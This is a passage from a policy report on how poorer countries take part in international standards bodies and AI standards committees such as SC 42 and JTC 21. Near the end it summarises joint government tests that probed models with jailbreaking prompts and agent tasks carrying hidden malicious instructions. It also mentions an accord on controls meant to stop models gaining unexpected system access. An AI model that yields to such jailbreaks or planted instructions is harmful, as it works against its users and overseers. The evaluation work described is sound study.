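China's record matters for poorer countries because it was one of them for much of this time. The United States Studies Centre says that China's leadership posts at ISO tripled between 2012 and 2023, which implies about 124 in 2012. China had increased its posts roughly sixfold by about the time it moved into the World Bank's upper-middle-income group, so a country does not have to be rich to win office at ISO.

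Influence over standards does seem to require a domestic industry. China's rise followed the growth of its manufacturing and research, and its government rewarded companies for sending experts as well as for submitting proposals. In 2021 it adopted a national strategy that called for more industry involvement in standards work and for aligning 85 per cent of domestic standards with international ones. Companies such as Huawei at first gained experience by hiring Western specialists who already knew the committees. South Korea, the home of Samsung and LG, also had a strong technical base. Both countries hold more patents than their shares of ISO leadership posts would suggest, so their influence in standards bodies has lagged behind their technology.

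Money may explain both patents and posts, as the United States Studies Centre acknowledges. National totals can also mislead because a multinational company can pay for employees in several countries to sit on the same committee for different national bodies. For example, an employer in California may pay for the time and travel of an expert who is counted as Singapore's.

In the 1990s India had about as many ISO leadership posts as China, and by 2022 it ranked third in the world for scientific and engineering articles. Its 2018 standards strategy called for more leadership positions. In 2024 it ranked 11th for participation at ISO, but held only 24 leadership posts there and no secretariat at the International Electrotechnical Commission. Science and official ambition were evidently not enough to win it many leadership posts. India has had more influence on spice standards at Codex, where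 it has a large industry behind it. But China's posts also lagged behind its research until about 2009, so India's may yet catch up.

China's influence on the content of standards is less clear than the totals suggest. A study ordered by the US Congress asked American industry about Chinese influence and concluded that China's effective influence at ISO and the IEC had grown only minimally, even though its participation and submissions had risen. American companies had reason to complain about a rival, which makes their answers more believable. SESEC's figures fit this conclusion. In 2021 China belonged to all 100 ISO committees that SESEC linked to digital technology but ran the secretariats of only seven, while the United States ran 24 per cent of them.

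The study found more influence at the ITU. Chinese companies supplied 4 per cent of contributions to telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55 per cent in 2021. But participants complained that dozens of low-quality proposals were swamping the groups. The facial recognition proposals show why even a few successes can matter to countries that buy the equipment. Huawei's record at the IETF is better evidence of influence, because its employees co-wrote documents that got through several years of review. But nobody has to use an RFC, and many are little used.

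Few countries could copy China. Its domestic market is so large that foreign companies have reason to negotiate over its preferred designs, and it can send experts to nearly 800 committees. South Korea is a more realistic model, but it was already far richer than Zambia or Nepal when its rise began. Countries outside China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, hold only 4.5 per cent of ISO's secretariats and convenorships, up from 1 per cent in 1998. Their share has barely moved in the past decade, while ISO was offering twinning and sponsorship. It might have fallen without that support, but any effect on the group's overall share must have been small.

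### Whether a grant can start the process

Defenders of participation funding can accept most of this and still argue that outside money is useful at the start. If a grant pays for an engineer's first trip, the engineer's employer may see the value of the work and pay for later ones. Comparing funded countries with self-funding ones would then be misleading, because some of the self-funders may once have needed a grant.

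Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, is the best example at the IETF. Silva, Silva and colleagues, in *Global Standards, Local Voices*, compiled attendance records for nearly all of the IETF's first 123 meetings. In 2007 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, launched fellowships for people from under-represented regions, and Brazilian attendance began to rise around then. Brazil's own Internet Steering Committee added travel grants in 2014. Two Brazilian universities then organised groups to follow meetings remotely, and 23 Brazilians attended in person when the IETF met in Buenos Aires in 2016. The Internet Society's programme ended in 2019. When the steering committee began a new scheme in late 2025, it supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians at the first meeting, including some who took part remotely.

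Foreign money came first and domestic money later, which fits the argument. But Brazilians had been attending since 1991, and the country already had a national research network. The record number in Buenos Aires was also partly due to the short journey. These figures measure only attendance, and South Americans still made up less than 1 per cent of authors in both counts.

Brazil's neighbours also had remote access, and the fellowships were not reserved for Brazilians. But most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have had fewer than five recorded participants in the IETF's history. Brazil had institutions ready to take over the cost, above all NIC.br, which manages the country's internet domain names and accounts for more attendances than any other identified organisation in the region. African attendance rose for several years from 2012, overtook Latin America's, and then declined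 after 2016. The fellowship programme continued for nearly three more years, so its closure cannot have started the decline.

Whom a donor funds may therefore matter more than how many trips it pays for. An engineer whose employer has agreed to keep paying for her time is a better prospect than one who must return to unrelated duties, but requiring such an agreement would exclude the countries with the fewest employers able to sign it. In those countries, a grant would have to cover part of a salary for several years. Researchers could use the IETF's public archives to trace former fellows, at least those since 2015, and see who employed them five years later and whether any of their drafts became RFCs.

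## Committee records for AI standards

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018 and is open to any national standards body. In Europe, two regional organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a committee called JTC 21 that writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act. ITU spreads its AI work over study groups that also deal with networks, security and multimedia. As at the IETF, much of the drafting happens between meetings, and someone has to pay for the drafters' time.

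### Output and pace

In December 2020, ISO listed six published standards and 22 under development for SC 42. By September 2025, the committee had published 40 standards, eight of them in the previous year, and had 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which SC 42 wrote for its parent committee on information technology. Seventeen of the projects were new.

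To finish 61 projects within ISO's 36-month limit, SC 42 would have to publish about 20 documents a year, two and a half times its recent rate. If each draft went out for comment three times in that time, a national body would have to answer 61 consultations a year to keep up, or more than one a week. The real number is lower, because some projects are technical reports, which skip some stages, but it would still overwhelm the typical standards body in a low-income country. Richer members also find the workload hard. The plan mentions "call fatigue", and the committee has surveyed its national bodies about it.

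Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, reports that JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. One of them, EN 18286, covers quality management for companies subject to the AI Act. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard can then presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

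To meet demand from regulators, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that JTC 21's standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments made during the enquiry then can't be addressed until the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, but for now, if a country first raises a problem at the enquiry, the standard may be published and used before the problem is fixed.

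Poorer countries have no vote in JTC 21 at any stage, because only European standards bodies can be full members of CEN and CENELEC. According to the Council of the EU, organisations from more than 20 countries participate in JTC 21. A Kenyan software company that sells in Europe may have to follow standards on which Kenya could not vote. Kenya's best formal route is SC 42, which shares some texts with JTC 21. For example, a specification on functional safety was due to go to a joint ballot of SC 42, JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee.

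ITU divides its AI work among several groups, so it has no single AI membership list to sort by country income. A regulator that wants to follow it all needs people in several groups.

### Members by income

An early presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists 22 participating members and 14 observers. A later public list has 41 participating members. The table sorts both lists by the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026.

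| Income group | Participating, early list | Observing, early list | Participating, later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower-middle | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Upper-middle | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| High | 20 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 41 |

At first, India was the only poorer country among the participating members, and Kenya and the Philippines were observers. The later list of participating members also included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Uganda, Egypt, the Philippines and Zimbabwe. Poorer countries then made up 17 per cent of participating members, compared with 38 per cent of ISO's whole membership. The three low-income countries made up 7 per cent, while the World Bank found 1.4 per cent across information technology committees.

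By September 2025 the committee had grown to 49 participating members and 26 observers. If none of the earlier 41 participating members had left, eight had joined. Poorer countries would then make up 14 per cent of participating members if none of the eight was poor, and 31 per cent if all were. Even the higher figure is below their share of ISO's membership.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that more than a third of SC 42's member countries are developing countries. Of the 41 countries listed, 13, or nearly a third, are low- or middle-income, but six of those are upper-middle-income, including China, Malaysia and Turkey.

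A seat on SC 42 is also weak evidence that a country's standards body is interested in AI. Uganda and the Congo belong to so many ISO committees that neither is likely to have an expert for each.

### Who holds the posts

ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab, also from the United States, as chair until the end of 2027. The business plan lists the convenors as of September 2025. The joint groups, which SC 42 shares with other committees, often have two convenors.

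| Group | Convenor's country |
|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Ireland |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computational approaches | China |
| Testing (joint) | United Kingdom (both convenors) |
| Health informatics (joint) | Japan |
| Functional safety (joint) | Italy |
| Natural language processing (joint) | France, South Africa |
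| Conformity assessment (joint) | Switzerland, Australia |
| Financial systems (joint) | Ireland, United States |

High-income countries hold 13 of these 15 convenorships, and China and South Africa, both upper-middle-income, hold the other two. The South African convenor represents ISO's committee on language, not SC 42. No poorer country holds one, and none appears among the former officers that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed.

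Small countries can hold convenorships. Ireland has three, more than any other country, and took over the foundational group from Canada between November 2024 and September 2025.

The two lists of officers also suggest that serving as a working group secretary can lead to a convenor's post. Three of the current convenors, Ning Sun of China, Nobuhiro Hosokawa of Japan and Aditya Mohan of Ireland, had earlier been secretary to one of SC 42's working groups. A secretary handles the documents and gets to know the editors, which is good preparation for running a group. In 2025, both working groups with a named secretary had one from the convenor's own country. ISO's twinning scheme for convenors could give an engineer from Rwanda or Uganda a similar start, provided her employer released her for several years.

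Project editors work more directly on the text of a standard than convenors do. When SC 42 reappointed its editors in October 2020, the United Kingdom had four of the 11 editorships, Germany and France two each, and China, India and Japan one each. The Indian editor, Gautam Banerjee, was responsible for a standard on managing big data analytics. His editorship is evidence at the third level, office, and India is the only poorer country with any evidence at that level.

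Sorting posts by country can hide who pays for them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that the chair of SC 42 is a vice-president of Futurewei, the research arm of Huawei. A table of countries would list his post under the United States, even though his employer belongs to a Chinese group. As chair, he must set aside the interests of both the country and the company.

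### Attendance in Singapore

SC 42 held its 17th plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. Two government agencies, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, organised it. Their opening-day press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), forecast that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts would attend. If that forecast was about right, roughly half of the committee's 75 member bodies took part. The release names seven of the countries, all high-income except China.

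People can take part in SC 42's plenaries without travelling. The committee says its hybrid plenaries attract about 250 people, half of them online. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 at the previous plenary, which it hosted that October. The committee met entirely online from 2020 to 2022. Its membership has grown every year, but much the same group of countries has continued to hold its offices.

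Delegates who attend in person travel unequal distances. By April 2026, SC 42 had held 11 in-person plenaries, in Beijing, California, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles, Delhi, Australia and Singapore. India was the only poorer country to host one, and none took place in Africa or Latin America.

The parent committee lists the countries at its meetings by name. For its May 2025 plenary, also in Singapore, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists 29 participating members and six observers. Six of these 35 were poorer countries: India, Lebanon, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Rwanda. For the São Paulo plenary a year later, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members and one observer, and only India and Nigeria were poorer countries. Two meetings are too few to establish a trend, and São Paulo is far from Rwanda and Lebanon. But Rwanda and Zimbabwe are both listed as participating members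 of SC 42, and their absence from the parent committee's São Paulo meeting suggests that they do not attend regularly.

### Company employees as drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has also examined JTC 21. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the group identified 143 members, 55 per cent of them corporate and 9 per cent, or about 13 people, from civil society organisations. In the national committees that follow AI standards, the group put the corporate share of experts at 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

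These shares are not unusual, since companies also employ more than half of the delegates that high-income countries send to ISO. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) makes a better argument when it objects that companies are writing rules for their own products, including rules meant to prevent violations of people's fundamental rights. A biased hiring system, for example, harms job applicants, who are much less likely than its maker to have an expert on the committee.

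The group complained to the European Ombudsman. In a letter to the European Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked how the Commission makes sure that the drafting is open and inclusive. The Commission has since replied.

Companies say they take part to improve the standards. An Oracle executive, quoted by the campaigners, wrote that the company would ensure that standards were "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". A more persuasive argument is that many of the people who have built and tested large AI systems work for the companies that sell them. Without their help, a committee could easily choose a metric that gives a different result each time, or a test that a developer can pass without making the system any safer. Companies also pay their experts for years, which no travel fund does.

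This is a good reason to let company engineers choose the method, but not to give them special authority over the pass mark. Suppose tests show a medical chatbot giving dangerous advice in 2 per cent of its answers in English and 9 per cent in Hausa. An engineer can say whether the figures are reliable and what it would cost to improve them. Nigerian patients and their doctors should have as much say as the manufacturer in whether 9 per cent is tolerable.

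Seat counts also don't show whose wording the committee accepts. In the ISO 26000 group, those who sent the most comments won the most changes. If JTC 21 works the same way, adding a few civil society seats would change little unless the people in them had time to write comments.

ITU's 2025 report on AI governance found that many delegations from poorer countries are short of time and money. Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, cites limited funds for taking part consistently in global policy meetings and weak coordination between governments, companies and civil society. Better coordination at home would cost less than travel and might achieve more, because a Kenyan official, for example, could then present a local university's test results at a meeting she joins online.

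### Support for taking part in AI standards

Much of the support aimed specifically at AI consists of training.

| Support | What it provides | What the organisers count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's AI Standards and Policy Workshop, April 2026 | Teaching on how to apply published AI standards | Countries invited (15) |
| ANSI and Singapore's workshop, April 2026 | Basic training for members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association | No figure announced |
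| SC 42's own outreach | Free workshops, contact with national bodies, training for editors | National bodies, experts, LinkedIn followers |
| ITU fellowships, for all subjects | Travel or a daily allowance | Awards, and contributions submitted |

ISO held its workshop for standards bodies and policymakers alongside the Singapore plenary. The workshop covered the use of AI standards in governance, so it could help a ministry adopt a standard that others had already agreed on. Some of the officials may later join SC 42, and a later check of the membership list would show how many of the 15 countries did.

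ANSI and Singapore's workshop had the broader aim of strengthening ASEAN members' capability in AI standards. Six of ASEAN's 11 members are lower-middle-income countries: Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Of these, only the Philippines is among the 41 participating members, so most of the others would need training before they could work on a draft. In June, ANSI (2026) announced an agreement with Enterprise Singapore to cooperate on standards for AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and additive manufacturing. Both partners already have experts and money, so the agreement will help Cambodia only if they keep training their neighbours.

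Singapore also had its own interest in training its neighbours. At the same plenary it proposed a standard for testing generative AI systems, and such proposals need votes and experts from other members. Seeking that support while hosting the training is not improper, but an official from Laos who learns about AI testing mainly from Singapore may come to see the subject as Singapore does. Twinning carries the same risk.

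The proposal shows what a small country can do with its own money. Singapore was only an observer on the early membership list. It then built a testing toolkit, AI Verify, and a programme for trying out tests on real applications, and used both as a basis for its draft. In September 2025, SC 42's plan had tentatively assigned the number of Singapore's standard, 42119-8, to a different testing subject at least five years away. Committees often renumber projects, but a member that arrives with a draft and engineers can evidently get its subject onto the agenda within months, which Rwanda could not do with a travel grant.

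SC 42 supports newcomers in smaller ways. Its free workshops take place twice a year, although the plan says it is unclear whether ISO, the IEC or both will produce them in future. The committee has also designed training for editors, which could help a first-time drafter more than a general introduction to AI. The plan lists 75 national bodies, more than 800 experts and over 7,000 LinkedIn followers as signs of the committee's growth. These figures show attendance at most, which is the first level of evidence.

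In December 2025, ISO, the IEC and ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul. A shared database of AI standards should also make it easier for a small standards body to find the few drafts that matter to it, but a rise in searches would not show that anyone had sent a comment. United Nations programmes for AI capacity have wider aims, such as skills and access to computing, so standards work competes with schools and data centres for the programmes' money.

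### What poorer countries ask for

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, has made some of the most direct requests. Its *SC Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) warns that African countries could end up without digital industries of their own and dependent on other people's tools and models. It recommends regulatory readiness, coordinated policymaking among African countries, and common standards that fit the continent's goals. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) proposes connecting the results of separate AI summits through a United Nations scientific panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others.

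African organisations used the 2026 Dialogue to ask for better access. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for sessions in places Africans can reach, which SC 42 has yet to offer, and for training for the public and officials. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* reports a similar appeal at a session on 19 March. CIPESA published a joint statement in which two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, ask for human rights, fair rules on data and public investment in AI infrastructure.

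Apart from the South Centre, these are civil society groups. They often disagree with their own governments, particularly about surveillance, so their demands may differ from what a ministry would tell its delegate to say. One official, James Kasigwa, who heads Uganda's standards body, won a seat on ISO's council for 2026 to 2028. He promised to press for members to take a larger part in technical work, according to Publicist East Africa's *Uganda Clinches Key Seat on ISO Council*. The council governs ISO and does not draft standards, but it can affect how much ISO spends on helping others draft them.

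Richer participants have endorsed the general request. MLex reports that officials at the Singapore plenary wanted more participation from emerging economies so that standards would reflect a wider range of uses. Participants in a roundtable described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* wanted the same for the Global South. Agreeing to this is free, but a request to test every chatbot in Hausa and Amharic would cost developers money and would show how far their support extends.

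Some of the African requests come close to that. The Global Center on AI Governance names deepfakes in elections and AI-facilitated violence against women as urgent problems. A delegate could turn either into a proposal for SC 42, such as a test of how often a system produces a fake video of a candidate when asked in Swahili. Somebody would have to write the prompts, run them on several systems and defend the results, and a general call for inclusion does not fund that work.

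### One bloc or several

Even with funding to participate, poorer countries might not want the same standards. India has a large software industry that sells abroad, and each additional test raises its costs. Rwanda buys most of its AI systems and has more to gain from strict tests that foreign suppliers must pay for. Nalwoga mentions Nigeria's push for control over its own data and Egypt's use of AI for development. These priorities could conflict if one country wanted to keep data at home and another wanted to attract foreign cloud companies. On this view, a single bloc would either adopt the position of its largest members or make only vague statements.

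The differences matter less for procedure. India, Rwanda and Nigeria could all support longer comment periods, plenaries in Africa and publication of attendance by country, since none of these favours exporters over buyers. On technical content, smaller groups look more promising. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share the cost of a Swahili test set, as 20 cocoa producers pooled their data on cadmium. Each country could still vote independently on everything else.

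## The texts of AI safety requirements

The main AI standards require companies to assess risks, run tests and keep records, but seldom specify which test to run or what score to reach. They also let companies choose whether to report results by language. A shared Swahili test set would help Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda in a committee only if the standard under discussion required companies to report results that way.

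### Processes, test methods and pass marks

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has these things and uses them. A company that tests its chatbot only in English and accepts a 5 per cent rate of unsafe answers could well pass the audit if it has documented its reasons and reviews the figure every year. An auditor who knew that the company also sold the chatbot in Tanzania might object, but could not cite a limit because the standard sets no maximum rate of unsafe answers.

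EN 18286, the European standard in force since October, works in much the same way but supports a legal requirement, Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, life-cycle control and documentation among the standard's subjects. Article 17 applies to companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing. The Act doesn't set numerical thresholds either, but requires these companies to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

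Standards on testing are more specific. SC 42's 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether a small change in the input, such as dirt on a road sign, changes the output. BSI, the British standards body, explains that engineers can't test every possible input, so they have to choose among methods with different strengths. Formal methods can prove that a property holds across a whole range of inputs, while statistical methods estimate from a sample how often the network fails. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft on the statistical methods in December. Documents like these give engineers a common way to measure robustness but don't set a required level.

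The European drafts go a little further. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18281 Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft on computer vision that defines several evaluation methods, gives guidance on choosing among them and sets requirements for applying its metrics. A company must therefore calculate its chosen metrics in the prescribed way, but it can still decide which ones to use. The cybersecurity draft may come closest to setting a pass mark. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it gives objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure adequately meets its goal. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), appeared in the same month.

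| Text | Metric | Test method | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Published 2023 |
| EN 18286, quality management | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | In force since October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029, robustness | Several on offer | Formal and statistical methods | User chooses | Statistical part in draft, December 2025 |
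| prEN 18281, computer vision | Several on offer | Rules for applying each metric | None in its stated scope | Draft |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Criteria for judging security measures | Criteria for judging security measures | Possibly, through these criteria | Enquiry from May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Project began August 2026 |

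Accuracy is among the least advanced subjects, although it might seem the easiest one on which to agree a number. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project in its present form. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to accuracy for use in the meantime. According to the guide, the subject is expected to appear in an earlier part of the same series, under a number now assigned to a draft on transparency.

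It makes sense to leave a pass mark out of the accuracy draft because, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes, the draft is not specific to any sector. An error rate of 2 per cent might be excellent for sorting parcels and unacceptable for reading cancer scans, so a single figure for both would be useless. The figure has to come from a more specific source, such as a rule for medical devices, a buyer's contract or the developer's own policy.

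European standards are also unlikely to require testing in Swahili. The AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, and a company has little reason to test them in a language that few of its European customers speak. The same product may then be sold in Nairobi with its European paperwork. SC 42 is a better place to seek a language requirement. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed the committee's ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language systems, as unfinished, and a rule on reporting results by language would fit in that standard.

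### One model, three results

Whether a model passes a standard can depend on such a rule. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of safety prompts in English and 10 per cent in Swahili. The standard allows at most 3 per cent, without specifying how to combine the results for the two languages.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight English and Swahili 95 to 5 | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% | 2.4% | Pass |
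| Weight them equally | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% | 6% | Fail |
| Use the worst language | 10% | 10% | Fail |

The model, its answers and the pass mark are the same in every row, so the weighting alone decides the result. The model passes if Swahili counts for less than 12.5 per cent of the score. If a delegate had won a stricter pass mark of 2.5 per cent but left the weights at 95 to 5, the model would still have passed.

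Weighting by use makes the score equal the share of all answers that are unsafe, but it gives the company little reason to reduce failures in less-used languages. If 95 per cent of questions arrive in English and the rest in Swahili, and the failure rates are 2 and 10 per cent, the score is 2.4 per cent. Halving the Swahili rate would reduce the score to 2.15 per cent. Reducing the English rate to 1.7 per cent would lower it slightly more, and would probably be easier.

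Judging a model by its worst language removes that incentive, but it requires far more testing. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2 per cent in each of 20 languages, and a laboratory tries 100 prompts in each. There is about a 95 per cent chance that the measured rate will exceed 3 per cent in at least one language, failing a model that deserves to pass. With 1,000 prompts per language, the chance falls to roughly one in five, but somebody has to write and check 20,000 prompts. A developer's engineer would be right to raise this in a working group. A delegate able to consult a statistician at home could respond with a compromise, such as a minimum weight for each language.

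### Where the numbers are chosen instead

Developers make many of the open choices in their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company writes the framework, can revise it, and usually decides whether a result is bad enough to act on. Outside experts may advise on these decisions, but countries don't vote on them.

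The United States has asked AI companies for common commitments but has not set common numerical limits. Under a September 2026 accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended and to stop them from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. The announced terms include no measurable limit, such as a maximum number of unauthorised accesses per 1,000 test runs, so each company could comply with a different standard.

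The companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Kenya had no part in the accord, though its citizens use some of the same models and would benefit if the controls worked.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It chooses the questions and converts the results into grades from poor to excellent. The benchmark is closer to a measurable requirement than most of the formal standards because it has a metric, a test and a scale. A regulator that adopted one of the grades as a minimum would also adopt the consortium's decisions about what counts as harm.

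Governments work on test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only poorer country among them.

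The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. It explains how to conduct a test but leaves others to set the required score. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States had much the same advantage as a country that brings the first draft to ISO. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a companion paper.

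Participation funding reaches these forums unevenly, and some of it goes to rich countries. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, gives grants to European standards experts. The three grant holders it lists for the accuracy draft are all convenors, two from France and one from Germany.

| Forum | Who takes part | Participation funding |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | Mostly training, plus ISO's general schemes |
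| JTC 21 | European standards bodies, with comments from partner organisations | EU grants for European experts |
| Government network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | No fund announced |
| Benchmark makers | Companies, universities and research groups | Project grants and free computing credits |
| Developers' frameworks | Company staff and their advisers | None |
| US accord | Six companies and the US government | None |
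| National programmes | Each country's own agencies and researchers | Varies, often foreign grants |

Even well-organised European organisations find the formal route expensive. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Trade Union Confederation is one of 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment on the draft of EN 18286. In a presentation published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the confederation said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The 34 national members hold the votes, and the confederation does not have 34 experts to send to them. It called its formal right to give an opinion "nice to have", but with "limited teeth".

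### The network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests, which are the best available record of what a poorer country contributes when governments test AI together. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first test as a proof of concept.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot with three benchmarks | Unsafe answers, and cybersecurity | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity |
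| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in the language tests |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Kenya's recorded role | None | Annotated and analysed Swahili answers | Wrote ten tasks, translated and annotated Swahili, helped analyse cybersecurity results |

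In the pilot, the model scored much higher on a general knowledge test in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested safety using 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, some only in part, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the main tests, another AI model judged the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its judgments.

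On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both would far exceed a 3 per cent limit on unacceptable answers, though many of the prompts were designed to provoke failures. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably, and the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

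The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were harmful requests, while others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction. Two models were tested, and one passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 per cent, than in other languages, but only one model did better in English.

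These numbers are too rough to base a pass mark on. With 156 tasks, a measured rate of 40 per cent could easily be eight points too high or too low by chance. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and they warn that translation errors sometimes broke the tools. If an agent fails because a tool's name was mistranslated, the failure does not show whether the agent is safe.

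The automated judges are a bigger problem. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages, which did not include Swahili. The highest rate was 18.9 per cent, in Japanese. In the third, the two judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A judge that is wrong about 15 answers in 100 cannot reliably measure whether a model has given three unsafe answers in 100. Any standard with a low pass mark would have to limit the judge's error rate in each language, or pay people to check its work.

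### New data or a new method

Kenya did more in the third exercise than in the second, but it mostly influenced the questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's framework, such as its metrics and scoring, from authority over its content. Kenya's ten tasks, about 6 per cent of the total, added fraud, phishing and impersonation, risks that Kenyan officials considered important. However, Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform, and they did not affect how the other tasks were scored.

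Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it. Kenya's was the only one of the four with no record of running models. National income does not fully explain the division of work, because Canada also ran no models in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some of the participants' work, and that a country may have preferred to specialise.

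Annotation can still affect a method by exposing its mistakes. Kenya's reviewers found that the AI judge had failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. Canadian reviewers noticed that a prompt about infringing T. S. Eliot's copyright made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The Telugu test included a question about the parentage of someone in Yokohama, because part of the data came from a Japanese research institute. The Canadian and Telugu prompts needed somebody to rewrite them for another country, and a larger translation budget would not have fixed them.

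Some participants got the method changed. In the second exercise, annotators could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own. Japan suggested hiding it, and in the third exercise Singapore kept the judge's verdicts off the main annotation sheet in response to feedback. This is good evidence of a requested change, the fourth level, although others may have asked for it too. Discussion among the institutes also led to a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. Kenya took part, but no single country is credited with the label in the published account.

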